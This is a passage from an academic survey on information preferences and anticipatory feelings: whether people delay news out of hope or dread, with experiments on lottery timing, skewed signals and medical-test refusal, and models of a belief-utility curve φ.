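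Impatience complicates the test, because people may want a good outcome soon even if they enjoy hoping for it. Losses are more informative about dread, since an impatient person would put a loss off. *Why wait?* (2026) represents dread of a loss L as a cost of κL per unit of waiting time. If the loss arrives at time T and the person discounts the future at rate r, the total cost is

L·e^(−rT) + (κL/r)·(1 − e^(−rT)).

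This rises with T if κ is greater than r. With r = 0.05 and κ = 0.10 a year, a loss of 100 counts as 100 if it comes today but about 104.9 if it comes in a year, so the person would rather have it now. *Why wait?* treats this preference as well documented. For gains, the corresponding evidence is people's willingness to postpone a pleasure, as Loewenstein's students did with the kiss.

Researchers can also vary a delay and see whether people take more risks. Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, did this with a large, representative panel of Norwegians who made risky choices for other people. The length of the delay had no effect on the average share who chose a lottery over a safe option, and the estimate was precise. But this is weak evidence about the hope or dread people feel over their own outcomes, because the choosers were not the ones who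 would win or lose.

The lottery players' habit of spreading their tickets over several draws also does not settle whether concavity is a sign of hope, because a player might do this either to enjoy hoping or to avoid the dread of a week with nothing to look forward to.

The most direct approach is to ask people what they feel. Kocher and colleagues gave participants real lottery tickets and had them report their emotions at intervals while they waited, because people's memories of their feelings are unreliable. Such reports can show whether hope or anxiety is stronger. To test for diminishing returns, researchers would also need to compare reports at several levels of v. Physiological arousal, which Averill and Rosenn measured, is less helpful because both excitement and fear can raise it.

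Comparing gains with losses might also help. People should put off news mainly about possible gains if hope makes φ concave, and mainly about possible losses if dread does. Chew and Ho expected φ to be concave for gains and convex for losses, in line with the adage "bad news first and good news last". *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) considers the opposite pattern plausible, with people wanting early news about good outcomes and avoiding it when the outcome could be very bad, but finds the experimental evidence inconclusive.

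Both patterns are compatible with dread, which can make one patient avoid a test because he fears the result and another demand it because he cannot stand the uncertainty. It is also not always clear what counts as a gain. A patient who thinks of himself as healthy may see the test as a threat, while one who already feels ill may see it as a chance of good news, even if both have the same v.

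## Do people delay news because they enjoy hoping?

If φ is concave everywhere, a person never wants early news about an outcome he cannot change. Experimenters can test this by letting people choose when to learn the result of a lottery. Some have also recorded how people feel during the wait, since they cannot distinguish hope from dread using only people's choices about information.

### How many people prefer to wait?

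In a 2008 experiment in Amsterdam, Kocher and colleagues gave 65 students 40 euros each. Each student had to spend about 7 euros of it on a Dutch lottery ticket, and could choose that night's draw or the next night's. Nobody could cash a winning ticket until after the second draw, so choosing the first did not get anyone the money sooner. At equal prices, 27 students chose the first draw, 14 chose the second and 24 were indifferent. Nine students still chose the second draw when its ticket cost 10 cents more than the other, and 13 still chose the first when its ticket was the more expensive one by the same amount.

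Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, used a much shorter wait. Each of 125 students at the University of Maryland picked one of three boxes. One or two of the boxes held $10, depending on the version of the task. The students could have all the boxes opened immediately or after two minutes, and they said how much money would persuade them to switch. About a quarter would switch for one cent, so they were close to indifferent. Of the rest, 65 percent preferred to know early, whether their chance of winning was one-third or two-thirds.

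In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) tested whether people would pay to hasten or delay news. Each of 194 subjects in California had two sealed envelopes. The small one had a 1 in 10 chance of containing $10, and the big one had the same chance of containing $100. For each envelope, subjects could pay 50 cents either to open it immediately or to leave it closed until the session ended 20 to 40 minutes later.

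The other two experiments forced people to choose between early and late news. Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, held a lottery that decided whether subjects in Bonn would receive 30 electric shocks, at the highest level they said they could tolerate. Subjects could learn the result at once or 12 minutes later, and any shocks began after 15 minutes either way. Peter and van Oldeniel (2023), in *Information preferences and reference points*, gave students in Groningen two lotteries that each had a 10 percent chance of paying 22 euros and otherwise paid 4 euros. Some students chose between learning the combined result the next day and learning it the day after.

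| Experiment | Stakes | Extra wait | Preferred early news | Preferred late news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | Lottery ticket | One day | 42% | 22% |
| Gul and colleagues | 1/3 chance of $10 | Two minutes | 50% | 26% |
| Ganguly and Tasoff | 1/10 chance of $10 | 20–40 minutes | 18% | 36% |
| Ganguly and Tasoff | 1/10 chance of $100 | 20–40 minutes | 43% | 25% |
| Falk and Zimmermann | Electric shocks | 12 minutes | 76% | 24% |
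| Peter and van Oldeniel | Two small lotteries | One day | 56% | 44% |

Early news is the more popular choice in every row except the one for the $10 envelope. Gul and colleagues also cite studies in which people often preferred early disclosure, including a 1997 study by Martin Ahlbrecht and Martin Weber. If everyone had a concave φ, only indifferent people who had to pick something would choose early news. Indifferent people choosing at random would split about evenly, which could explain the result in Groningen but not the 76 percent in Bonn.

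A concave φ may still describe a minority. Gul and colleagues gave their subjects four problems, and in two of them the news could arrive in steps. Someone with a strictly concave φ would choose late news in all four, and 11 percent did. Another 19 percent always chose early news, as a convex φ requires, and 16 percent were always indifferent, as a linear φ requires. The remaining 54 percent fit none of these patterns. Some may have chosen carelessly. If the model applies to the rest, their φ would have to be concave at some levels of v and convex at others.

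Choosing early news doesn't show that φ is convex, because people may have other reasons to want it. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that early news about income is useful even in standard theory, since it helps people decide how much to spend now. This can hardly matter for $10 and a wait of two minutes. Temptation is harder to rule out. The results in *Information and Temptation* (2023) suggest that people's preferences for useless information may be inconsistent over time, so someone may look at news that they had earlier preferred not to see.

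Sales of real lottery tickets are also hard to interpret. Kocher and colleagues cite a study of the American Powerball lottery in which sales rose as each draw approached, and only about 8 percent of tickets were for a later draw. Buyers seem not to want a long wait, but late purchases don't rule out a long period of hoping, because someone who plans on Monday to buy a ticket on Wednesday can start dreaming on Monday.

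### Do the odds and the size of the prize matter?

Chew and Ho found that people were most likely to delay news about a small chance of a large gain. A φ that is concave at low values of v and convex at high ones can produce this pattern. Suppose that a prize has a utility of 1 and that the person wins it with probability p. With φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, he prefers late news if φ(p) is greater than p. An example is

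φ(v) = v + v(1 − v)(¼ − v).

This function always increases, and it is concave below about v = 0.42 and convex above. The second term is positive when v is below one-quarter and negative above, so the person waits when the prize is unlikely and wants to know early when his chances are better.

Chew and Ho also found no correlation between hopefulness and attitude to risk. This is consistent with the simplified model, in which the curvature of φ need not be related to a person's aversion to late risk. The finding is evidence against the idea that people who delay news are simply those who like to gamble.

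In Ganguly and Tasoff's experiment, subjects had a 1 in 10 chance of winning $10 from a small envelope and the same chance of winning $100 from a big one. The share who paid to open the envelope rose from 18 percent for the small one to 43 percent for the big one, and the share who paid to keep it closed fell from 36 to 25 percent. The fall is a problem for a concave φ. If a subject values money in proportion to its amount, the two envelopes are together worth $11 on average. Opening the small one changes that expected total to $10 or $20, while opening the big one changes it to $1 or $101. The average is still $11 in both cases, but the possible totals are further apart for the big envelope, so someone with a concave φ would be even less willing to open it. Anyone with a concave φ who paid 50 cents to keep the small envelope closed would therefore do the same for the big one, but at least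 about 11 percent of the subjects paid for the small one and not the big one.

These subjects may have a φ that is convex in some places and concave in others, or they may have been more curious about the larger prize. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* reports five experiments with 2,361 participants, who were more inclined to seek information when it seemed more important, even if they couldn't use it in a decision. The simplified model can't represent this kind of curiosity because v doesn't include the importance of a question.

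The amounts also seem surprisingly large. Someone who pays 50 cents to keep the small envelope closed for half an hour gives up half the envelope's average value. Ganguly and Tasoff worried that some subjects had not trusted the lottery, so they repeated the experiment with 99 people who could see the banknotes and rolled the dice themselves. This time people could pay as little as 5 cents, yet only 34 percent paid anything to hasten or delay the news, compared with 83 percent before. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that people were more frugal because the experimenters were close by.

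The effect of prize size on delay also changed, with people now paying more to postpone news about the larger prize (12.3 cents on average) than about the smaller one (8.7 cents). But in both experiments, when subjects had to compare the envelopes directly, more of them paid to open the big one instead of the small one than the reverse (54 versus 8 percent in the first experiment, and 18 versus 10 percent in the second).

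### Does it matter whether chance has already acted?

A gambler faces the same odds with a coin lying under a cup as with a coin that nobody has tossed yet. If he can choose between date 1 and date 2 both for looking under the cup and for tossing the other coin, φ treats the two choices the same way, because his continuation utility changes by the same amounts on the same dates.

*Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* (Nielsen, 2020) found that people preferred to learn an outcome later when Nielsen described the options as a compound lottery, in which chance decides the outcome in stages. When the options were sources of information about the outcome, people preferred to learn it early. They were willing to pay for their preference in both cases. No single φ can produce both results, and neither can any other theory in which utility depends only on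 what people believe at each date.

Hope might explain the difference if people enjoy hoping while an outcome is still open but feel merely curious once they know that chance has settled it. Gul and colleagues describe Nielsen's comparison as being between outcomes drawn before people choose and outcomes drawn afterwards. *Timing and skewness of information revelation* (Diecidue, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer experiments that separated when the outcome was drawn from how the options were described. They ruled out the early draw as the cause of the difference, so the description is a likely cause. In the last experiment, which used lotteries with three possible outcomes, people preferred early news under both descriptions.

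A 2015 experiment by Florian Zimmermann also casts doubt on the idea that people want to prolong an open lottery. Gul and colleagues report that his subjects would win if three dice, still to be thrown, added up to more than a certain number. Of these subjects, 45 percent wanted all three throws on the first day, 24 percent wanted all three on the third day, and the rest preferred one throw a day. Nielsen's compound lotteries are therefore not typical of lotteries still to be drawn. They are also a poor guide to medical tests, since a patient usually either has the illness or doesn't before he decides whether to find out.

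### Curved utility or distorted probabilities?

Kocher and colleagues discuss another explanation for delay, based on George Wu's 1999 model, in which people who have to wait give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose a prize has utility x and probability p. The person values an early draw at p·x and a late draw at f(p)·x, where f is a weighting function that exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. They prefer to wait if f(p) is greater than p.

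With a distortion function φ and φ(0) = 0, he would value the late draw at φ(px) and the early draw at p·φ(x). He would therefore wait if

φ(px)/φ(x) > p.

For a fixed prize, the left side depends only on p and rises from 0 to 1, like a weighting function. An experiment with only one prize therefore cannot distinguish the two models. Varying the prize may not help. If φ(v) = √v, the left side is √p for every prize, so the person behaves exactly as if he had the weighting function f(p) = √p. Abdellaoui, Diecidue, Kemel and Onculer compare the utility and probability-weighting approaches in *Temporal Risk Resolution* (2021).

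The models can be distinguished if φ is not a power function. In Wu's model, a larger prize strengthens a person's preference between an early and a late draw but never reverses it. More people in Ganguly and Tasoff's first experiment should then have paid 50 cents to keep the big envelope closed than to keep the small one closed. Fewer did, which is evidence against both weighting and a concave φ. In the second experiment, people paid more to delay news about the larger prize, as weighting predicts, so the two experiments together do not settle the question.

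Another test is to vary the odds. If weighting explains the delay, people should delay mainly when a good outcome is unlikely, and Chew and Ho found that they do. They concluded that their data supported a recursive model in which people depart from expected utility when they evaluate risk that is resolved late, so their explanation combines a preference over timing with a form of weighting. Gul and colleagues found almost no difference between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning, but neither chance is small.

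Falk and Zimmermann used more extreme odds. Their subjects picked five of ten envelopes, half containing red cards and half blue ones. In one group, a single red card brought the shocks, which left a 1 in 252 chance of escape. In another group, the shocks came only if all five cards were red, so the chance of shocks was 1 in 252. A third group faced even odds. Of the people with almost no chance of escape, 80 percent wanted to know early, compared with 73 percent at even odds and 75 percent of those who were almost certain to escape. Larry Epstein had shown that a model combining anticipatory feelings with probability weighting could produce a different pattern, in which people want early news when the good outcome is likely and late news when it is unlikely.

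The comparison is fairly weak, because with only about 30 people in each group it could have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. People also learn little from news of a nearly certain outcome, so some may have chosen to hear it early without caring much. Still, few people in the first group chose to wait 12 minutes for the news, even though they had the kind of faint hope that people are supposed to cherish.

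Cappelen and colleagues fitted a model with a probability weighting function to the choices Norwegians made for other people. They found no difference in weighting between shorter and longer delays, but people may weight probabilities differently when they wait to learn their own outcomes.

Evidence for probability weighting would count against φ, but not necessarily against the idea that people enjoy hoping. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a player exaggerates his chance of winning because he spends so much of the wait thinking about the jackpot, which is a fair description of someone who enjoys hoping.

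### What people feel while they wait

Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) distinguish wanting to savour good outcomes and avoid dread from simply preferring to have accurate beliefs earlier or later. Most of the experiments above recorded only choices, which either motive could explain, but Kocher and colleagues also measured emotions.

After choosing their tickets, the students rated the importance of several motives on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for the thrill they expected during the wait raised the odds of choosing tomorrow's draw by 29 percent, while each extra point for curiosity lowered them by 32 percent. Expected anxiety had no clear effect. These ratings are the best evidence that people delay news because they enjoy the wait, although the students may have been justifying choices they had already made.

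The students then took home five short questionnaires to fill in between the first session and the second. Text messages reminded them to do so. Hope, excitement and curiosity were much stronger than anxiety and irritation throughout. The positive emotions faded after the first session and rose again in the last few hours before the second draw, much as Jevons had described for a holiday.

Students who expected more hope or thrill reported somewhat more hope while they waited, with correlations of about 0.25. But these were the only two of 16 correlations between expected and actual emotions that were significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Kocher and colleagues also found little sign that students who had preferred the early draw felt worse while they waited.

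The wait was therefore pleasant on the whole, but only 14 of the 65 students had chosen it when the prices were equal. The simplified model allows for this, because in it people who enjoy hoping delay news only if hope has diminishing returns. The questionnaires could not test whether hope has diminishing returns, because the students held similar tickets with similar odds.

The students also chose a date for a second ticket, and most wanted a draw on each night. Of the 33 who held a ticket for tonight, 23 wanted the second one for tomorrow. Of the 32 who held a ticket for tomorrow, 23 wanted the second one for tonight. Whichever ticket they already held, a person with a concave φ would choose tomorrow for the second and a person with a convex φ would choose tonight. Neither shape of φ explains why most students in both groups chose the other night.

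Diminishing returns from hope do not explain it either, although they could explain why lottery players buy a few tickets every week. In Amsterdam, students held both tickets until the first draw, whichever dates they chose, so they did not have a separate wait for each ticket. After that draw, two tickets for the next night would have given them more hope than one. They may have wanted to enjoy two draws, or to avoid a questionnaire they had to fill in whenever they had no result to look up. On average they rated the joy of two draws at 4.0 out of 7 and the wish to avoid a boring task at 3.7.

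In their experiment, Peter and van Oldeniel described the same lotteries to some students as gains and to others as losses from a starting balance of 52 euros. Hope should make people delay news mainly about gains, and dread should make them delay news mainly about losses. But 55 percent chose early news about gains and 57 percent chose early news about losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is a weak test of dread, though, because even the unluckiest student went home with 8 euros.

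People have more reason to dread electric shocks, and Falk and Zimmermann found that a distraction made people more willing to wait for news about them. Two further groups of 30 began a general-knowledge quiz that paid for good performance, and stopped after four minutes to choose when to learn whether they would get the shocks. One group knew that the quiz would then continue at a computer from which they couldn't see the shock equipment. The other group had to sit in front of the equipment with nothing to do. About 48 percent of the group that went back to the quiz wanted early news, compared with 80 percent of the group that sat in front of the equipment.

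Subjects in the two groups had the same chance of the same shocks, so the curvature of φ cannot explain the difference unless φ changes with the surroundings. The subjects were not just trying to concentrate on the quiz either. When Falk and Zimmermann replaced the shocks with a lottery for 2 euros, 69 percent of those who went back to the quiz wanted early news, compared with 62 percent of those who did not. A better explanation is that early news would have made the shocks harder to ignore. In *Attention and Dread*, Falk and Zimmermann (2024) again conclude that people are more willing to wait for news when they can turn their attention elsewhere.

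Ganguly and Tasoff found something similar when they asked 236 people when they would take a test for an invented disease that would not appear for many years. Of these, 58 percent would take the test, 26 percent would put it off, and 16 percent would avoid it. How well people said they could keep the disease out of mind strongly predicted later testing, but how much they feared it was at best a weak predictor. The shares were almost the same for a second invented disease that people found much more frightening. People who delay a test to stop thinking about a disease may not be enjoying the hope that they are healthy.

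## Can one curve explain people who want some kinds of news and not others?

Most of the experiments so far offered people a choice between hearing everything now and hearing everything later. News can also differ in kind. For example, one medical test may be good at confirming health and another at confirming illness, and a patient might want only the first. A positively skewed signal can confirm only the good outcome, and a negatively skewed signal can confirm only the bad one.

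### Five studies of skewed news

*Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) reports three laboratory experiments and two field studies on which kind of news people prefer. In the first experiment, 700 people at the University of Michigan each had an even chance of winning $10. An experimenter rolled a die and covered it with a cup, so the result was fixed but hidden. A computer then gave each participant a clue to the result. They could do nothing useful with the clue, and about 30 minutes later someone lifted the cup.

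The clue was the color of a ball, which the computer drew from one box if the participant had won and from another if not. The boxes held different mixtures of red and black balls. If the winners' box holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the losers' box holds only black ones, the signal is positively skewed: a red ball proves that the participant has won, while a black ball lowers the chance of having won from 1/2 to 1/3. In the negatively skewed mirror image, a black ball proves a loss and a red ball raises the chance to 2/3. The instructions stated what each color would mean, so participants didn't have to apply Bayes' rule.

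The two signals in each pair are mirror images whose posteriors have the same variance, so a preference between them is not a preference for more or less information. The table lists the pairs and the results of a second experiment, in which 250 people each made several choices. Some of the signals are only partly skewed, meaning that they lean in one direction but never reveal the answer with certainty.

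| Chance of winning after a positively skewed signal | Chance of winning after a negatively skewed signal | Preferred positive skew, experiment 1 | Preferred positive skew, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0.33 | 0.67 or 0 | 79% | 67% |
| 0.75 or 0.44 | 0.56 or 0.25 | 67% | 81% |
| 0.86 or 0.31 | 0.69 or 0.14 | 74% | 73% |

In the second experiment, fewer than 5 percent of participants said they were indifferent, which is a problem for some newer theories. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that Kőszegi and Rabin's model of disappointment and Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's model of suspense and surprise both predict that people with even odds are indifferent between mirror images.

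The field studies concerned information that people often avoid though it may be useful. In one, 626 adults aged 40 or over answered a survey about genetic tests for the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Everyone carries two copies of the APOE gene. One variant of the gene lowers the risk, another raises it, and the most common one is neutral. About 28 percent of participants said they would refuse a test that identified both copies. Of these refusers, 19 percent would take a test that detected only the protective variant, but 4 percent would take one that detected only the risky variant. The survey did not offer real tests, so these answers are hypothetical.

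In the other field study, 600 people took two short intelligence tests online and guessed how they would rank among 100 participants. Someone who guessed 40th could learn whether they ranked 30th or better (positively skewed feedback), whether they ranked 50th or worse (negatively skewed feedback), both, or neither. Participants put these four options in order of preference, and options they placed higher were more likely to be carried out. No feedback was preferred to full feedback by 107 participants. Of these avoiders, 35 preferred some partial feedback to none, and 26 of the 35 put the positively skewed kind first. But most of the 35 would have accepted either kind, since 31 preferred positively skewed feedback to none and 31 preferred negatively skewed feedback to none.

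The signals in the field studies differed in how informative they were. Only 5 to 10 percent of people carry the protective variant of APOE, so most people who take that test learn only that they lack it, which they already expected. Someone who avoids information may accept the test because it is unlikely to reveal much. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their field studies cannot always separate a taste for skewness from a taste for more or less information.

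Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reran the analysis from the original replication files and obtained the same results. Other statistical tests led to the same conclusions. A mistake in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but the reproduction adds no new data. Nielsen, and separately Diecidue and his colleagues, ran new experiments. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, both found a preference for positive skew when the options were sources of information, but not when they were compound lotteries.

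### What a concave curve can explain

If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, continuation utility v is the probability of winning. At a prior of 0.5, the positively skewed signal in the top row of the table is worth ¼φ(1) + ¾φ(⅓), and its mirror image is worth ¾φ(⅔) + ¼φ(0). The difference is

¼·[φ(1) − 3φ(⅔) + 3φ(⅓) − φ(0)].

The expression in brackets depends on how the curvature of φ changes between 0 and 1. It is positive if the third derivative of φ is positive, which means that the slope of φ is convex. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove more generally that a person prefers positive to negative skew in every pair of this kind exactly when the slope of the utility function is convex. Concavity is a condition on the second derivative, so it does not determine which kind of skew a person prefers.

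With φ(v) = √v, the positively skewed signal is worth 0.683 and the negatively skewed one 0.612. The square root is steepest near zero, so a message that destroys all hope does the most harm. The function used earlier to represent dread, v − k(1 − v)², has a third derivative of zero, and someone with that φ is indifferent between the two signals for any k. With φ(v) = (3v − v³)/2, which is also increasing and concave, the negatively skewed signal is worth more, at 0.639 against 0.611. People with any of these three functions avoid useless news, but they rank the two signals differently.

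They all prefer no news to either signal, as the curvature theorem requires. In experiment 1, some groups chose between one signal and a clue that revealed nothing. The table compares their choices with the values √v gives. The premium is the average amount participants would have needed to be paid to give up the signal, with negative amounts for those who preferred no news.

| Signal | Chance of winning afterwards | Average of √v | Chose it over no news | Average premium |
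|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0.5 | 0.707 | – | – |
| Positively skewed | 1 or 0.33 | 0.683 | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Symmetric | 0.79 or 0.21 | 0.674 | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Negatively skewed | 0.67 or 0 | 0.612 | 72% | 11.3 cents |
| Full news | 1 or 0 | 0.500 | 70% | 7.6 cents |

The square root ranks the four informative signals in the same order as the average premiums do, although the gap between the last two premiums could easily be due to chance. But it wrongly ranks no news above all of them. A fixed reward for learning anything, such as the relief of curiosity, would correct this, but φ includes no such reward. The averages also combine people who like information with people who avoid it, so the order may not describe any single participant.

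Chen overgeneralizes when he writes that a globally concave φ cannot capture the preference for positively skewed signals that avoiders often have. His numerical example compares a signal with posteriors 1 and 1/3 to one with posteriors 2/3 and 0, and √v, which is concave, ranks them the way he wants. But a concave φ cannot produce a strict preference for the positively skewed signal over no news when there is nothing to decide. Chen is right that it also cannot produce prior dependence, which means wanting information at some priors and avoiding it at others.

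The second experiment tested concavity directly. Of the 250 participants, 54 preferred no news to full news. These 54 then chose between a positively skewed signal and a less informative symmetric one. Someone with a strictly concave φ would take the less informative signal, but only 24 did. The participants who preferred full news made a similar choice, but their symmetric signal was the more informative one. Someone with a strictly convex φ would take it, but about a third did not. Even allowing for some careless answers, more than a third of all participants made choices that fit neither shape.

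The Alzheimer's survey is weaker evidence against concavity, because its instructions mentioned that early diagnosis can help people get treatment and plan ahead. At a prior of 0.5, the table implies that someone with φ(v) = √v loses 0.024 from the positively skewed signal, 0.095 from the negatively skewed one and 0.207 from full news. If each also had a planning benefit of 0.05, he would accept only the positively skewed one. A concave φ and a modest practical benefit can therefore explain why some people refuse the full test but accept the one for the protective variant.

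Practical benefits can also favor negative skew. Among the imperfect tests, the patient with φ(v) = √v preferred the one that could prove he was sick but not that he was healthy, and he needed proof of illness to get treatment.

### A curve that bends both ways

To explain why someone would choose a positively skewed signal over no news when nothing depends on it, φ must be convex somewhere. Chen suggests an inverse S-shaped function, concave at low values of v and convex at high ones, like the one that reproduced Chew and Ho's findings. Another example is

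φ(v) = v + v(1 − v)(1 − 2v).

The curve φ always increases, and it changes from concave to convex at v = 0.5. At a prior of 0.5, the positively skewed signal is worth 0.556, no news 0.5 and the negatively skewed signal 0.444. The bad message from the positively skewed signal leaves the person with a one-in-three chance of winning, but φ(⅓) is 0.407, so he feels better than his odds would justify. The good message from the negatively skewed signal gives him a two-in-three chance, but φ(⅔) is only 0.593, so he feels worse than his odds would justify because he is close to a win but not yet sure of it.

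As with the earlier function, whether someone prefers full news to no news depends on the prior. No news is worth more than full news at a prior of 0.25 (0.344 versus 0.25), but less at a prior of 0.75 (0.656 versus 0.75).

At a prior of 0.5 he is exactly indifferent to full news, so he is not yet an avoider like those in the experiments. Moving the bend slightly to the right gives

φ(v) = v + 2v(1 − v)(0.6 − v).

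At even odds, the positively skewed signal is now worth 0.589, no news 0.550, the symmetric signal 0.533, full news 0.500 and the negatively skewed signal 0.478. He accepts only the positively skewed signal. The general conditions that Masatlioglu and colleagues give for this pattern are that utility is concave below the prior and convex above it, and that a fall in the person's chances hurts more than an equal rise pleases.

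Most participants wanted full news and preferred positive to negative skew, which requires a convex φ with a convex slope, such as v³. At even odds, this function assigns a value of 0.5 to full news, 0.278 to the positively skewed signal, 0.222 to the negatively skewed signal and 0.125 to no news. No single φ can describe both these participants and the avoiders.

The *Online Appendix for Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* describes the third laboratory experiment, in which 232 people had either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of winning. Of those asked to choose between full news and none, 63 percent chose full news when the chance of winning was 10 percent, and 89 percent did when it was 90 percent. In the comparisons between positive and negative skew, 65 and 69 percent preferred positive skew when the chance was 10 percent, and 89 and 85 percent did when it was 90 percent.

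Both results fit the inverse S-shaped examples, which have a positive third derivative everywhere and imply that people refuse full news only at low priors. But each person faced only one prior, and each comparison involved only about 40 people. If the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between 63 and 89 percent means roughly a quarter of people would want full news at the high prior but refuse it at the low one, while most would want it at both.

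### What no curve can explain

In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) describe a patient who prefers more accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy, and less accurate ones when he is fairly sure he is ill. They prove that a model in which people get utility from their beliefs cannot explain these preferences.

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a person updates by Bayes' rule and ranks signals by the average of u, a continuous function of his posterior that does not depend on his prior. He may also have a decision to make, since u can include the benefit of the best action at each belief. The theorem also requires a condition they call uniformity near an extreme prior. When the person is nearly certain of some particular outcome, he must rank full news either at least as high or at least as low as every other signal.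 He then ranks full news the same way at every prior.

To prove this for two outcomes, let q be the probability of the good outcome, and let d(q) be u(q) minus the straight line that joins u(0) and u(1). Because posteriors average to the prior, subtracting the line changes the value of every signal by the same amount at any given prior, so it does not change their ranking. Full news always moves q to 0 or 1, where d is zero, so its value under d is zero at every prior.

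Suppose that he ranks full news at least as high as everything else when he is nearly certain of the good outcome. Take any belief x below 1 and a prior p that is above x and very close to 1. Some signal will leave him either certain of the good outcome or at x. It leaves him at x with probability (1 − p)/(1 − x), so it is worth

[(1 − p)/(1 − x)]·d(x).

This cannot be more than zero, because full news is at least as good. So d(x) is not positive. Since x could be any belief, d is never positive, and no signal can beat full news at any prior. If he instead ranks full news lowest, the same argument shows that d is never negative, and a similar signal covers the case where someone is nearly certain of the bad outcome.

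A person with the inverse S-shaped φ rejects full news at a prior of 0.25 and wants it at 0.75. This is consistent with the theorem because the example does not satisfy the uniformity condition. Chen's explanation is that the theorem needs at least three outcomes, but the proof above uses only two. With φ(v) = v + v(1 − v)(1 − 2v) and a prior of 0.9, full news is worth 0.9 and no news 0.828, so the person prefers full news to none. But a positively skewed signal that leaves them either certain of winning or with a one-in-four chance is worth 0.9125, which is more than full news.

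He therefore differs from Eliaz and Spiegler's patient, who wants the most accurate test available when he feels confident. The third laboratory experiment cannot distinguish the two, because it compared full news only with no news. An experimenter could distinguish them by offering people with a 90 percent chance of winning a choice between full news and a positively skewed signal. If those who choose full news also prefer it to every other signal when they are nearly certain of winning, but refuse it when their chances are poor, no φ can describe them.

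### Does a flexible curve still make predictions?

If φ can take any shape, the model can explain a great many choices, and requiring φ to increase hardly narrows the possibilities. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that opposite wishes can lead to identical choices about news, because adding a straight line to φ does not change those choices. For example, 2q − q² rises with q and −q² falls, but they differ only by the straight line 2q. Two people with these functions will therefore choose the same signals, even though the first hopes for the outcome and the second hopes against it.

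But φ does connect a person's choices at different priors. A signal that leaves him either certain of the outcome or at some belief x differs from full news only when he ends up at x. So for any φ, he prefers this signal to full news exactly when he would refuse full news at a prior of x. For example, anyone who prefers the positively skewed signal with posteriors 1 and 1/3 to full news must also refuse full news when his prior chance of winning is 1/3.

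Eliaz and Spiegler use a similar connection to rule out a newspaper reader who thinks the left is probably correct and prefers a paper with a slight left-wing bias to an objective one, and an objective one to a paper with a slight right-wing bias. The left-wing paper will either prove him wrong or leave him almost certain of his view. Since he prefers it to the objective paper, he must dislike full news when he is almost certain. The right-wing paper will either prove him correct or weaken his confidence, but he will still be almost certain if he started out confident enough. Since he prefers the objective paper to this one, he must like full news when he is almost certain. These two requirements contradict each other, so no φ gives him these preferences at every level of confidence above one-half.

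Gul and colleagues tested this kind of connection with their three boxes. In one problem, one box held $10. A student could have her own box opened immediately, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart. If the first of these held the prize, she knew she had lost. Otherwise her chance rose from 1/3 to 1/2, and she waited another minute. In the other problem, two boxes held $10 each. If the first of the other two boxes was empty, she knew she had won. Otherwise her chance fell from 2/3 to 1/2.

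In both problems, the gradual option has a two-in-three chance of leaving her at even odds for a minute; otherwise, she learns the outcome as soon as she would with the immediate option. With φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, she prefers gradual news in both problems if φ(½) is above one-half and immediate news if it is below. Yet among students with a strict preference, 61 percent chose gradual news when there was one prize and 41 percent did when there were two. About 21 percent of all the students strictly preferred gradual news with one prize and immediate news with two, while about 6 percent had the opposite preferences. No distortion function can explain either pattern. Careless choices could produce both, but they would not make one so much more common than the other.

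Gul and colleagues explain the difference with a model they call peak-trough utility, in which people give extra weight to the best and worst moments on the way to an outcome. Here the peak and trough are the student's highest and lowest chances of winning. With one prize, gradual news raises the average peak from 0.556 to 0.611, because she sometimes reaches even odds before she loses, and leaves the average trough unchanged. With two prizes, gradual news leaves the average peak unchanged and lowers the average trough from 0.444 to 0.389, because she sometimes falls to even odds before she wins. Someone who enjoys high points and dislikes low ones will want gradual news only when there is one prize. A function of her current belief cannot represent this, because even odds feel different to her after a rise than after a fall.

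These students liked gradual news when it could confirm a loss but not a win, which seems to contradict the preference for positive skew. Masatlioglu and colleagues reply that the prior changed along with the skewness, so the two problems do not isolate a preference for either kind of skew. Students also compared each gradual option only with immediate news, never with the gradual option skewed the other way.

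The simplest version of peak-trough utility, in which feelings are otherwise linear in the chance of winning, cannot reconcile the two studies. A student who makes the majority's choices about the boxes must put positive weight on both the peak and the trough. At even odds, the positively skewed signal in the Michigan experiment has a lower average peak and a lower average trough than its mirror image, so she would prefer negative skew. The conflict disappears if feelings also follow the curve v + v(1 − v)(1 − 2v) and the peak and the trough each have a weight of 0.05. She then prefers positive skew at even odds, gradual news with one prize and immediate news with two. But when all the boxes open together and only one holds a prize, she would rather wait two minutes to find out, whereas most of the students with a strict preference wanted to know at once.

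## Do refusals of medical tests fit this model better than its rivals?

In laboratory lotteries, people usually have a few dollars at stake and wait minutes or days for the outcome. A patient who refuses a medical test may give up a treatment that would save his life, and he may live with the uncertainty for decades. A theory of information avoidance should explain his choice. But people avoid tests for many reasons besides fear, and several theories explain that fear differently.

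### How many people refuse?

In the 1990s Caryn Lerman and her co-authors studied families with hereditary cancer. Kőszegi reports that 40 percent of high-risk people declined a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer, and that 57 percent in a later study declined to learn their results for a type of colon cancer. The results were free and immediately available, and the researchers guaranteed anonymity, so cost and worry about insurers don't explain the refusals well. In a 1998 study by the same group, 169 of 396 people declined their results on the breast-cancer genes.

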